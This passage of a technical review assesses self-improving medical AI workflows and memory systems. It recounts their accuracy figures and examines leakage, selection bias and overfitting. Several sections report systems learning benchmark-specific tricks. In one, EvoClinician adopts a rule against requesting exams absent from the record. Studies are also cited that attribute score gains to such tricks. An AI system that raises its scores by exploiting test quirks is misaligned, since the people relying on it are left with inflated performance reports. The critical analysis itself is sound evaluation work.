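*Learning to Be A Doctor* shows the workflow at iterations 0, 3 and 6. At iteration 0 it is a single node that takes the photograph and returns the diagnoses. The search program added everything else in the later graphs, including the image search. AFlow, by comparison, starts with ready-made operators. A single node is a sensible starting point for an experiment because it is almost the same as the direct answer that the workflow has to outperform.

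The search seems to have worked mostly by adding and rewording. Zhuang and colleagues tested this by disabling one operation at a time, using GPT-4o on SkinCon. Without node removal, the workflow got one fewer case right on top-1 accuracy, three more on top-3 and one more on top-5. Those differences are too small to mean anything. Perhaps six or so iterations produce little worth removing. A longer search could accumulate nodes that add cost without helping, and removal would then matter more.

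### The scores

The team compared the searched workflow with three simpler methods. In the first, the model answers directly from the photograph. In the second, it reasons step by step before answering. In the third, a hand-designed method called a round table, several model agents discuss the case and agree on an answer. The table gives top-1 accuracy, with the number of correct cases in brackets. The case counts were calculated from the percentages, assuming 222 SkinCon cases and 120 cases in the six-class set.

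| Backbone model and test set | Direct answer | Step by step | Round table | Searched workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SkinCon | 20.27% (45) | 18.47% (41) | 21.17% (47) | 29.28% (65) |
| GPT-4o, six classes | 50.83% (61) | 55.83% (67) | 45.83% (55) | 90.83% (109) |
| GPT-4o-mini, SkinCon | 11.71% (26) | 6.31% (14) | 10.81% (24) | 13.51% (30) |
| GPT-4o-mini, six classes | 27.50% (33) | 22.50% (27) | 25.83% (31) | 45.83% (55) |
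| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SkinCon | 17.12% (38) | 14.86% (33) | 15.77% (35) | 28.83% (64) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six classes | 40.00% (48) | 36.67% (44) | 35.00% (42) | 95.83% (115) |

The Claude results come from slides dated August 2025 that were apparently generated automatically from a revised version of the paper, so they deserve slightly less trust than the other results. The slides contain at least one error, a minus sign where the top-5 score went up. But every percentage in them corresponds to a whole number of cases, which would be unlikely if the program had garbled the figures.

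The searched workflow has the highest top-1 accuracy in every row, but its lead varies widely. With GPT-4o-mini on SkinCon, it leads by four cases. On the six-class set, the same model gains 22 cases, but the resulting workflow, at 45.83%, is still less accurate than a single direct answer from GPT-4o. This gives developers little reason to hope that a good graph will let them use a cheap model.

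Even the best workflow on SkinCon, GPT-4o's, gave a wrong first diagnosis in 157 of 222 cases. In 110 of those, the right disease was not among its first five answers.

### Recounting the SkinCon result

The workflow's reported accuracy of 29.28% matches 65 correct answers out of 222 cases, not a test set of 224, where 65 correct would give 29.02% and 66 would give 29.46%. Every other SkinCon percentage in the results and ablations also fits 222 cases. Two images seem to have dropped out, perhaps because a model refused to answer or a file failed to load. Two images can't change the result much. Counting both as wrong would lower the accuracy only to 29.02%.

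Each score also seems to come from one run over the test images, given the whole numbers, since an average of several runs would usually include fractions of a case. The published figures don't show how much the score varies when the same workflow runs again or, more importantly, when the whole search restarts from the single node and arrives at a different graph.

What can be calculated is the uncertainty that comes from having tested on a limited number of photographs. The 95% intervals for top-1 accuracy with GPT-4o on SkinCon (by Wilson's method) are:

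- 23.7% to 35.6% for the searched workflow, with 65 correct;
- 16.3% to 27.0% for the round table, with 47 correct;
- 15.5% to 26.0% for the direct answer, with 45 correct.

The differences could be real even though these intervals overlap. If the scores came from separate groups of photographs, the workflow's lead would be 9.0 points over the direct answer (interval 1.0 to 17.0) and 8.1 points over the round table (interval 0.1 to 16.2). So the workflow is probably better than both on photographs like these, though its true lead could be very small.

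All the methods were tested on the same photographs, so comparing them case by case gives a sharper test. The workflow got 20 more cases right than the direct answer, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many errors it corrected and how many it introduced. If it corrected 30 of the direct answer's errors and made 10 new ones, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If it corrected 60 and made 40 new ones, the evidence would be borderline. Only the case-by-case answers can show which is closer to the truth. They would also matter to a clinic, because misdiagnosing 40 patients whom the old system would have diagnosed correctly is serious even if average accuracy improves.

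With GPT-4o-mini, a lead of four cases in 222 is well within what chance produces.

### The six-class set

On the six-class set, the searched workflow's lead over the direct answer is far too large to be sampling error, whatever its cause. With GPT-4o, the interval for the searched workflow runs from 84.3% to 94.8%, and for the direct answer from 42.0% to 59.6%. GPT-4o-mini's gain is smaller, at 18.3 points, but its interval of 6.4 to 30.3 still excludes zero.

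The top-5 scores on this set are much less informative because a list of five diseases out of six leaves out only one. A random ranking would include the right disease 83.3% of the time. GPT-4o scored 100% with the searched workflow and 86.67% when answering directly. GPT-4o-mini's workflow scored 85.83%, only three cases above chance. The top-3 scores are more informative because a random ranking would reach only 50%. GPT-4o scored 95.00% with the workflow and 78.33% when answering directly.

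Seven of the simpler methods' nine top-5 scores are below the 83.3% expected from ranking the six diseases at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, scored 73.33%, which is 88 cases where chance would give about 100. That shortfall is too large to be luck. It is odd because a top-5 ranking leaves out only one disease of six, and a model with any ability to tell skin diseases apart should not do worse than chance at choosing which one.

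A likely explanation is that the lists often contained names from outside the six, or fewer than five different names. A model might write "atopic dermatitis" where the label is "eczema", and a strict comparison would mark the answer wrong. If this happened often, part of the workflow's gain could come from learning the dataset's names for diseases, which would not help a clinic. The workflow could learn these names through the image search, because the pictures come with the dataset's labels, and through the prompt changes, because the search program is given the correct labels of the training images. If the prompts already listed the six names, something else must explain the poor scores. Anyone with the raw answers could check this quickly.

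An independent measurement also suggests that the baselines are low. Hirsch, Hertl and colleagues (2025) gave several models 500 photographs of psoriasis, vitiligo, erysipelas and rosacea, with a standard prompt that asked for one diagnosis. GPT-4o got 67.8% right and GPT-4o-mini 63.8%. The photographs and diseases were different, and four conditions are easier to tell apart than six, so these scores should be higher. The gap between the two models is more surprising. It was 4 points in this study but 23 points for the direct answers on the six-class set. The set-up, such as the prompt or the matching of answers to labels, may have lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on the six-class set.

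### Better structure or more labelled photographs

The comparison in *Learning to Be A Doctor* can't separate the effect of the workflow's structure from the effect of extra information, because the searched workflow had the image search and the simpler methods didn't. Similarly, a doctor who can consult an atlas of labelled photographs will usually do better than one who can't, even if both organise their work the same way.

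The ablations help to separate the two. When Zhuang and colleagues barred the search from adding the image-search node, top-1 accuracy on SkinCon fell from 29.28% to 21.62%. In cases, with GPT-4o throughout, the results are:

| | Without labelled photographs | With labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One model call | 45 of 222 | no published result |
| Searched workflow | 48 of 222 | 65 of 222 |

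Without the image search, the gains from error analysis, new nodes and new prompts came to three cases over a direct answer and one over the round table. The top-5 scores show the same pattern. The full workflow had the right disease among its first five answers in 112 cases, the workflow without the tool in 82 and the direct answer in 80. We would expect this if the labels on similar photographs supplied disease names that GPT-4o would not have produced without them.

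The image search may not explain the whole gain. When the team disabled changes to prompts instead, accuracy fell to 19.37%, or 43 cases, slightly worse than a direct answer. In that test the workflow search could still add the image-search node, but the node brought no benefit. Perhaps a language model needs an instruction on how to use the labelled photographs, for example to compare the border and surface before accepting a label. In that case the tool and the prompts only help together, and the 20 extra cases can't be divided between them.

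The ablations are also fairly noisy. If the scores are treated as coming from separate groups, the interval for the 17-case drop without the image search runs from a loss of 15.7 points to a gain of 0.4. Each ablation presumably also needed a new workflow search, which could have gone better or worse by luck.

The most useful result would be the one missing from the table. To get it, a developer would run the same image search, put the retrieved photographs and their labels into a single prompt with a few sentences of advice on how to use them, and ask GPT-4o for a diagnosis. A score close to 65 would mean that the graph had added little or nothing, while a score close to 45 would make the case for searching over structure much stronger. A still simpler comparison would leave out the language model and return the label of the most similar photograph. Both would be cheap to run. At one cent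 a call, the single prompt would cost \$3.42 for all 342 test images. A comparison at equal cost would also have to account for the workflow's extra calls.

The ablations cover only SkinCon, so it is unknown how far the much larger gain on the six-class set depends on the image search. The search tool raises a further problem on that set.

### Possible copies of the test images

The image search index holds only the images from the six-class set that are outside the training, validation and test splits, so it contains no test files. With augmented images, this may not prevent leakage, because a random split can put one version of a photograph in the test set and another in the index. This would cause the same leakage as when the clinic photographs one patch twice.

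Some arithmetic shows how common this could be. Take an invented collection of 2,000 images, consisting of four versions of each of 500 photographs. A random draw puts 220 images in the three splits and leaves 1,780 in the index. A test image has three sister images, and it escapes the problem only if all three also happen to fall in the splits. The chance of that is

$$\frac{219}{1999}\times\frac{218}{1998}\times\frac{217}{1997}\approx 0.0013,$$

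so about 99.9% of the test images would have at least one sister image in the index. With only two versions of each photograph, the share would still be 89%.

Splitting by source photograph prevents this leakage by keeping all versions of a picture in the same split. *Learning to Be A Doctor* describes its splits by numbers of images and doesn't mention such a rule. Leakage may still not have occurred, since the team may have grouped the versions without saying so or drawn the test images from photographs with no copies.

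The scores give mixed evidence on whether the workflows copied diagnoses from retrieved images. GPT-4o rose from 50.83% to 90.83%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 40.00% to 95.83%. The model that was weaker on its own ended up ahead, which could happen if the answers came mostly from the retrieved labels and hardly at all from the model's own knowledge. However, GPT-4o-mini reached only 45.83%. A copy of the test photograph with its diagnosis attached ought to help a small model too, since copying a label takes little skill. Either GPT-4o-mini's workflow made poor use of the image search, or it had none, or the copies were rarer than the invented example suggests.

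Leakage of this kind would not explain the SkinCon gain, because that collection contains no artificial copies of its photographs. Milder leakage is possible if SkinCon contains several photographs of the same patient.

To check for leakage, a developer can compare each test image with the whole index, remove any indexed picture of the same lesion, and rerun the finished workflow without repeating the search that produced it. If accuracy stays around 90%, leakage was not the cause, but if it drops towards 50%, most of the gain came from how the data was split.

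### The consistency measure

The team also reports a measure of consensus accuracy called cons@64. The name usually means that a model answers the same question 64 times and only its most frequent answer counts. A system scores well this way if it reliably gives the right answer, which matters in medicine because the same photograph shouldn't be diagnosed as melanoma on one run and a harmless mole on another.

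*Learning to Be A Doctor*, however, refers to 64 samples per class. That makes 384 samples across the six classes, but the test set has only 120 images. If the classes are equally large, each has 20 test images, and 64 samples can't be spread evenly over them. The samples might be repeated answers to a few images in each class, or they might be 64 different images, most of which would have to come from outside the test set. The obvious source would be the rest of the collection, which is also the material in the search index. The image search could then return the same file it was given, and the workflow would score well for finding it. The consistency result is hard to use until the team explains how it drew the samples.

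### Repeating the study

The April 2025 version of the paper does not link to any code, and there seems to be no independent replication. In the revised version, the original team partially replicated the result by adding a third backbone model, Claude, which shows that the gain was not specific to GPT-4o. But the added experiment appears to use the same test images and probably the same index, so any fault in the splits would affect the Claude results in the same way.

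Newer models have since replaced all three backbone models, and repeating the study with a current model would require new baselines. The workflow's lead could shrink if the newer model recognises more diseases unaided, because it would have less to gain from a folder of labelled photographs. The lead could also grow if the newer model is better at analysing its own errors and proposing repairs. To support an exact repeat, the team would help most by releasing the lists of files in each split and the answers to each test image. Other researchers could then carry out the paired comparison and look for copies without paying for model calls, even after the providers have withdrawn the models.

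## Systems that learn from past cases without changing the graph

Much of the skin workflow's gain seems to have come from looking up labelled photographs. Many medical systems similarly look up written lessons from past cases. This design, called memory evolution, keeps the graph and the model weights fixed, although some systems also rewrite their own prompts.

The cycle has four steps:

1. The system finishes a case and keeps the trace.
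2. It receives feedback, which can be the correct diagnosis, a score or another model's criticism.
3. A language model reads the trace and the feedback and writes a lesson of a few sentences.
4. When a later patient resembles the earlier one, a search finds the lesson and adds it to the prompt.

The search usually compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a small model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists.

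Agent Hospital was an early version of this design. According to *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, its agents practised on 20,000 simulated patients per task and stored what happened. MedAgentSim also used simulated consultations. By contrast, *SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) uses "self-evolving" for a system that refines its literature search within a single question and carries nothing over to the next.

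### Libraries built from finished cases

*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DxEvolve, a system for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. The model starts with the patient's history and, one step at a time, can request a physical examination, named laboratory tests or a scan of a named region. It can also search lessons from past cases, 35 clinical guidelines or the PubMed database. The program reveals only the results the model requests. A run that produces no diagnosis within 20 steps counts as wrong.

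After each case in the learning pool, a language model condenses the trace into a "diagnostic cognition primitive", a short lesson with three parts:

- the experience pattern describes the patient's presentation so that the search can find it, and may name the correct diagnosis and common wrong ones;
- the test-ordering experience lists which tests to request first and when to go further;
- the diagnostic decision experience explains how to weigh the findings.

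In one example, a woman with right-sided pain, vomiting and previous abdominal operations had cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, but the system diagnosed a bowel obstruction caused by scar tissue. The resulting lesson is to use ultrasound before other scans and not to blame scar tissue just because the patient has had surgery.

The model that writes these lessons receives unusually detailed feedback: the correct diagnosis, a rule-based critique of the tests requested, and a list of the tests the patient's doctors ordered.

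Ren and colleagues used MIMIC-CDM, a set of 2,400 records from a Boston hospital, all for patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. They built the library from 2,000 patients and tested on the other 400. They then applied the same library to 293 patients from the Chinese PLA General Hospital. The table gives accuracy gains, apparently in percentage points, averaged across four open-weight backbone models: two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7.

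| Test cases | Gain over the benchmark's own stepwise system | Gain over DxEvolve without lessons |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CDM | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Chinese hospital, three diagnoses covered by the library, translated | 10.2 | 5 |
| Chinese hospital, original Chinese records | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Chinese hospital, two diagnoses new to the library, translated | 17.1 | 4.5 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of the lessons alone, which was roughly half as large in the Chinese hospital as in the Boston one. The largest gain in the table, 17.1 points on new diagnoses, came mostly from the stepwise workflow. The lessons' share of that gain is also uncertain, because it averages two diseases with equal weight and one of them, urinary tract infection, had only 11 patients. One more correct answer among those 11 would raise the average by 4.5 points.

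Ren and colleagues compared DxEvolve with doctors on 80 MIMIC-CDM cases that the doctors had diagnosed in an earlier study. DxEvolve's best accuracy was 90.4%, against 88.8% for the doctors, a difference of about one patient. The doctors had the complete record from the start, whereas DxEvolve had to request each result. But DxEvolve had lessons from about 2,300 patients with the same four diseases at the same hospital. Ren and colleagues call the doctors' score an anchor, not a head-to-head comparison.

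The paper also argues that lessons improve as cases accumulate. Two physicians, who didn't know which lessons were early, gave 20 late ones an average of 4.47 out of 5 and 20 early ones 4.17. The evidence from their use is weaker. The late lessons came from the last 300 of 2,000 cases and made up 15% of the library, but they accounted for only 12.4% to 13.5% of retrievals. Even in cases where lessons corrected an error, late lessons made up 13.9% to 15.9% of those retrieved, about what random retrieval would give.

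In one published trace, the model seems to use MRI results before requesting them. At step 4, it searches for lessons about a patient with swelling of the gallbladder wall and a narrowed outlet of the bile duct. Both findings first appear in the MRI report at step 5, and the ultrasound at step 3 had shown no thickening of the wall. The steps may have changed order when the team edited the trace for print. The code is public, so someone with access to the records could check.

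*EMR* builds its library from multiple-choice medical questions. A planner node chooses the relevant specialties, a node for each specialty analyses the question, and a summary node picks the answer. Another model compares that answer with the answer key. It writes a "golden" lesson after a success and a "warning" after a failure, each at three levels: a general principle, a reasoning pattern and a concrete case. If a new lesson closely resembles an old one, a language model merges the two or discards the new one. For most sources, the team used half of the questions to write lessons, in five passes, and the other half for testing.

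With the small model Qwen3-8B, EMR averaged 81.1% over nine test sets, compared with 77.8% for the hand-built MDAgents and 79.6% for EvolveR, the best of the rivals that learn from experience. With GPT-4o, EMR's lead over MDAgents shrank from 3.3 points to 1.5 (93.9% against 92.4%), and EMR was behind by 1.3 points on one set, the Indian exam questions of MedMCQA.

The ablations with Qwen3-8B on MedQA, a set of US licensing questions, say more about memory:

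- the full system scored 81.0%;
- with lessons but no planner or specialists, it scored 78.1%;
- with planner and specialists but no lessons, it scored 74.3%.

The lessons contributed more than the team of specialists did. Leaving out the warnings lowered the score by 2.6 points. Lessons written by GPT-4o raised Qwen3-8B's score to 83.9%, which suggests that a developer could build the library once with a strong model and then use it with a cheaper one.

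### Revising after every case

EvoClinician keeps learning during its evaluation, whereas DxEvolve and EMR finished their libraries beforehand. In *EvoClinician*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the system 915 cases from reports in ten major medical journals, one at a time in a fixed order. One language model plays the patient and answers questions, and a second returns the examination and test results recorded in the case report. A third, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the true one and grades it from 0 to 100. Each question and medical test also has a cost in arbitrary units.

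After each case, a grader model labels every action in the trace, for example as high-yield, inefficient or a critical error. An "evolver" model uses these labels to edit a list of short rules in the diagnosing model's prompt. It also stores individual actions in a memory, with their context, result and label. The rule list and the memory both have a maximum size, so weak entries eventually drop out. The system receives the judge's grade but never the true diagnosis, so it has no confirmed diagnosis to learn from unless the grade is high.

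The table shows the average grade on all 915 cases. Evo-Memory stores experience but keeps its prompt fixed. EvoTest, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, revises both its stored experience and its prompt.

| Backbone model | Fixed prompt | Evo-Memory | EvoTest | EvoClinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 | 52.0 | 57.9 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
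| MedGemma-27B | 41.0 | 44.8 | 49.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.9 | 42.5 | 46.6 | 48.0 |

The judge gives a grade of 40 to 69 to an answer that is only partly right, such as one that names the correct organ system but the wrong disease, so the grades are not percentages of correct diagnoses.

EvoClinician's advantage over EvoTest is clearer in cost. With Gemini 3 Pro, it spent 1,275 units per case, while EvoTest spent 1,605 and the fixed prompt 1,380. When the grader ignored cost, EvoClinician's spending rose to 1,510, but its average diagnosis grade fell only from 59.8 to 58.6. Removing the labels for individual actions lowered the grade more, to 54.6. Updating only the prompt gave a grade of 56.7, and updating only the memory gave 55.3.

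Early cases shape the rules applied to all later cases, so presenting the cases in a different order could produce a different system. He et al. used the same order throughout, so the size of this effect is unknown.

EvoMDT also revises itself after each task, but it recommends cancer treatments instead of making diagnoses. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) describes it as a five-agent workflow that has a medical knowledge base and rewrites its prompts using its own feedback on its output. The review *Precision oncology* lists four types of agent: diagnostic, therapeutic, safety-monitoring and coordinating. It reports tests on six public question sets and four real-world datasets, covering breast cancer, lung adenocarcinoma, liver cancer and lymphoma. Physicians also took part in a single-blind evaluation. The review concludes that EvoMDT's decisions were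 comparable in quality to those of human tumour boards and took less time.

A system can generate its own feedback immediately and at little cost. But if the model wrongly assesses a drug as safe for a certain patient, it will probably approve its own recommendation of that drug, and the mistake will remain in the revised prompt.

### Lessons about the test instead of the patient

Some of what these systems learn may be useful only on the benchmark. DxEvolve's library comes entirely from patients with one of four diseases, and its lessons can include the disease's name. Any retrieved lesson is therefore a strong hint about which answers are possible, which the version without lessons doesn't get. In the Chinese hospital, the lessons added almost as much for diagnoses outside the library (4.5 points) as for those in it (5 points). The hint should help only with diagnoses in the library, so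 this result suggests that it isn't the main explanation there. This evidence is weak, because only 50 patients had diagnoses outside the library. Researchers could measure the hint's effect directly by listing the four disease names in the prompt of the version without lessons.

In a plainer example, EvoClinician asked for a neurological examination of a 36-year-old woman with dizziness and blurred vision. The case report didn't contain one, so the simulator returned "not available" and the grader labelled the request inefficient. The evolver then added a rule that included the words "do not request exam items that are not recorded". In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient, and a neurological examination is basic care for these symptoms. The simulated patient may also give hints, because it invents missing details that fit the true diagnosis.

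One exam question in *EMR* is about what a trainee surgeon should do when a senior colleague tells him to leave a mistake out of the operative report. The system retrieves a lesson about distinguishing "process steps" from "final actions", which is as much exam technique as medical ethics. It uses the lesson to choose between two reasonable options by considering which comes first.

Testing lessons from one benchmark on another gives a rough idea of how much carries over. Lessons from MedQA raised EMR's accuracy on other MedQA questions by 6.7 points, while lessons from MedMCQA raised it by 3.2 points, about half as much. The two exams also differ in medical content, so the difference isn't all due to test-taking skill.

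### When the correct diagnosis comes late or never

All four systems get their feedback as soon as a case ends:

| System | What it revises | Source of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| DxEvolve | Stored lessons | Recorded diagnosis, rule-based critique and the doctors' test orders |
| EMR | Stored lessons | Exam answer key |
| EvoClinician | Prompt rules and stored actions | A model's grade against the hidden diagnosis, and the cost |
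| EvoMDT | Prompts | The system's own assessment of its output |

Zhu and colleagues imagine future clinical agents that learn from the outcomes of their own use. Clinics learn many of those outcomes months later or never. A skin clinic, for example, can be certain what a lesion was only if someone takes a biopsy. For other patients, it may have to wait until they come back.

Suppose a man has a melanoma without pigment, which looks like a firm pink bump on his shin. The workflow diagnoses a dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, the doctor agrees, and nobody takes a biopsy. The system counts the case as a success and records the lesson that a firm pink bump on the lower leg without pigment is a dermatofibroma and needs no biopsy.

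Over the next six months, the search retrieves this lesson for 40 patients with similar bumps, 2 of whom have melanomas. Without the lesson, the workflow would give each of the 40 a 4% probability of melanoma and refer them all, because the penalties used earlier for missed melanomas and referrals set the threshold for referral at 2.5%. With the lesson, it lowers the probability to 1% and sends all 40 home. None of them has a biopsy, so no biopsy result contradicts the lesson, and the system writes 40 more like it.

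In the seventh month the first man returns, and a biopsy shows melanoma. Deleting the lesson from his case would still leave the 40 others it helped produce. If the library merges similar lessons, as EMR's does, all 41 may have become one general rule with no link to any patient.

Learning only from biopsied lesions avoids this problem but introduces a different bias. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, and doctors biopsy 150 lesions and find 45 of them. Then 30% of the lessons will describe melanomas, compared with 5% of all the lesions, and the system may start to refer far too many people. If the system instead counts all 850 lesions without a biopsy as harmless, only 5 of those lessons (0.6%) are wrong. But these five describe melanomas that look harmless, so the search will tend to retrieve them for the next patient with a similar melanoma.

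*EMR* comes closest to testing the effect of bad lessons. With 20% irrelevant or low-quality entries added to the library, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MedQA fell from 81.0% to 79.3%, and with 40% it fell to 78.4%. These small drops are reassuring about entries of that kind, but less so about cases like the pink bump, where the lesson is relevant and well written but wrong.

A safer design would mark each lesson as confirmed or unconfirmed and keep the unconfirmed ones out of the search until a biopsy or a fixed period of follow-up settles the diagnosis. DxEvolve already stores whether the system's diagnosis was correct in the case behind each lesson, so adding a third value, "unknown", would be a small change. Each lesson should also list the earlier lessons that the system retrieved during that case, so that a developer can find the 40 later lessons that derive from a bad one. The clinic could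 also call back some of the patients who had no biopsy, mainly those whose lesions were difficult for the workflow, because a random tenth of the 850 would include only 0.5 missed melanomas on average.

Ren and colleagues built the library from closed records, which avoids the delay but does not remove the selection bias. MIMIC-CDM contains no patients who went home with unexplained abdominal pain, although emergency departments see many of them.

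### Stored lessons compared with graph edits

A single lesson is easier to review than a graph edit. The two physicians who rated DxEvolve's lessons needed no programming, and their overall ratings agreed closely. A reviewer judging a new node or edge has to understand what every later node will do with the changed input. But there are far more lessons to review. The skin workflow reached its final form in about six iterations, whereas DxEvolve wrote a lesson for each of about 2,000 cases. At two minutes per lesson, one physician would need about 67 hours to read them all. The 40 lessons that were rated are about 2% of the library.

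Deleting a lesson is also simpler at first than removing a node from the graph. The rest of the system still runs, while removing a node can leave other nodes waiting for its output. But later lessons may draw on the deleted one, and they remain in the library. A developer can fully undo a graph edit by restoring the previous version of the graph. Removing all of a lesson's effects from the library with the same certainty requires a dated copy from before the lesson was added, and restoring that copy loses every lesson written since.

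Graph edits are much easier to test than lessons. A new node usually affects most cases, so a few hundred test cases are enough to show its effect on the score. A lesson affects only the cases that retrieve it. If a system had 2,000 lessons and each of 400 test cases retrieved three, the test would cover at most 1,200 lessons and miss at least 800. A dangerous lesson about a rare presentation is likely to be among those missed. To test the lesson about pink bumps, a developer would have to collect cases of pink bumps with confirmed diagnoses, including some melanomas, and run the workflow on them with and without the lesson.

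EvoClinician's prompt rules fall in between. The rules are in plain language, the list has a maximum length, and the model receives the whole list with every case. A clinician could read the list in one sitting, and a developer could test it as a single version, if the system stopped rewriting it during use.

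## Testing whether the search has overfitted

A workflow search overfits when it raises the score through features of the validation cases that new patients won't share. This can happen for four main reasons, and each needs its own test.

| Why the score rises | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The program kept the candidate that was luckiest on the validation cases | Score the chosen workflow once on untouched cases, and repeat the whole search |
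| Some part of the system has already seen the test patients | Split by patient and source, and use cases newer than the models' training data |
| The benchmark gives the answer away | Remove or alter the part of the case that should matter |
| The task is narrower than the clinic's | Add other hospitals, skin tones, disease frequencies and diseases outside the list |

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured overfitting outside medicine. They tested three programs that revise the prompts, tools or control code around a fixed model. They looked for tricks that worked only on the benchmark, switched them off and measured how far the score dropped. In the 21 settings where the score on the search cases rose significantly, they attributed an average of 54% of the rise to overfitting. That share was about 85% in the 13 settings that used a household simulation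 or a multiple-choice maths test, and about 3% in the other eight, which used programming and creative tasks.

### The luckiest candidate

Imagine a search that achieves nothing. Seven candidate workflows all have a true accuracy of 30%, and each runs on 50 validation cases. The skin-disease search in *Learning to Be A Doctor* worked under roughly these conditions, with 50 validation images and about six iterations after the starting version. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

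$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 points. The program keeps the candidate with the highest score. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of $K$ scores exceeds the true accuracy by an average of

$$\sigma\,\kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The integral averages $z$ over the cases in which one candidate lands at $z$ and the other $K-1$ land below it. For seven candidates $\kappa_K$ is 1.35, so the bias is $6.5 \times 1.35 \approx 8.8$ points. The winner will show about 39% on average, although its true accuracy is 30%.

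The number of candidates matters less than the number of cases. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives $\kappa_K$ as 1.03 for four candidates and only 1.77 for sixteen. With 500 cases, the standard error falls to 2.05 points and the bias to 2.8.

These figures are too high for a real search, because all candidates run on the same cases. If the 50 photographs happen to be easy, all seven scores rise together, and that doesn't help any candidate beat the others. We can write the error of candidate $k$ as $c + \eta_k$, where $c$ is the part that all candidates share. The shared part averages zero, so only the spread of $\eta_k$ contributes to the bias. Suppose two equally good workflows differ on a share $d$ of cases, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. The variance of the difference between their scores is then $d/n$, which must equal $2\sigma_\eta^2$,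 so

$$\sigma_\eta = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

Two workflows with independent answers and 30% accuracy would differ on 42% of cases, which gives 6.5 points again. Workflows that descend from the same parent differ much less often. A developer can find $d$ in the validation logs. The bias for seven candidates, in points, is:

| | 50 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors ($d = 0.42$) | 8.8 | 2.8 |
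| Results differ on a fifth of cases ($d = 0.20$) | 6.0 | 1.9 |

*Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated machine learning, reports a measured bias of 0.27 points, while a bound that ignores the shared cases gave 1.30. Part of the difference comes from how the two quantities are defined, since the measurement compared the luckiest candidate with one that was already well chosen.

In most searches, some candidates really are better than others. Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation $s$ of 5 points and $d$ is still 0.20. The formula that Hu and Tang use gives the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate as $s^2/(s^2+\sigma_\eta^2)$. With 50 cases the winner leads by 9.1 points, of which 5.0 are real, and with 500 it leads by 7.0, of which 6.5 are real. A larger validation set should therefore give both a better choice and a less inflated score.

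Hu and Tang tested for overfitting by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of items. With 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen items by 13 to 20 points, and with 256 items by 1 to 5. The larger set also led to better instructions on a question-sorting task but not on school maths. In a follow-up, the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that was already good, a starting point closer to that of a developer with a working system. With 16 items, scores on those items rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on unseen items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, such as requiring a statistically significant gain, did not lead to better final instructions.

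A lucky score can also block later improvements. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a run in which one unusually high score became the standard for later candidates, and the program rejected the next eight. To fix this, the team measured each accepted version again before judging the next. In another run, three accepted versions first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, then 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. Repeated runs on the same cases, as in AFlow, average out the randomness in a model's answers but can't correct for 50 cases that happen to suit one candidate.

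An untouched test set can reveal overfitting, because luck on the validation cases doesn't carry over to new ones. But if the developer changes a prompt after a disappointing result and tests again, the test set becomes a second validation set. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gives an example of overfitting from outside workflow search. A coding agent revised a method for predicting a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 versions, the prediction error on the six models used in the search fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, it rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

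The test set also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. An accuracy of 30% measured on 200 cases has a standard error of 3.2 points.

A single test score describes only one workflow, so a developer has to repeat the search from the start several times to find out whether the search itself is reliable. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) repeated runs of agents that store lessons in memory and found that the best and worst runs of the same experiment differed by up to 10 points. The order of the tasks also affected the results, which is a reason for caution about EvoClinician's single fixed order. Five runs of the invented skin search would cost about \$4,000. The developer should choose among the five workflows by validation score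 and publish all five test scores, because choosing the highest test score would reintroduce the selection bias.

### Cases the system has already seen

Test data can leak into a workflow even if the developer keeps it out of the search. In the skin workflow, the test patients' cases might appear in the image-search collection, the stored lessons, the backbone model's training data or the results of a live literature search.

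Splitting by patient solves the problem for the collection and the lessons. It has to keep all of a patient's images together, even those of different lesions, because photographs of one man's five moles taken on the same afternoon share the same skin, lighting and camera, and often the same diagnosis. Splitting by source solves the problem for material from one textbook or video, and for altered copies like those that may have affected the six-class skin set.

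The developer should then look for matches that the split missed, as with the six-class set. Suppose 30 of 200 test photographs have a close match, and the workflow gets 27 of these right (90%) but only 85 of the other 170 (50%). Leakage would explain the difference, but the matched photographs might instead show common diseases that are easy to recognise and have many similar pictures in the collection. If the workflow still gets about 27 of the 30 right without the matching pictures, those pictures don't explain its higher score.

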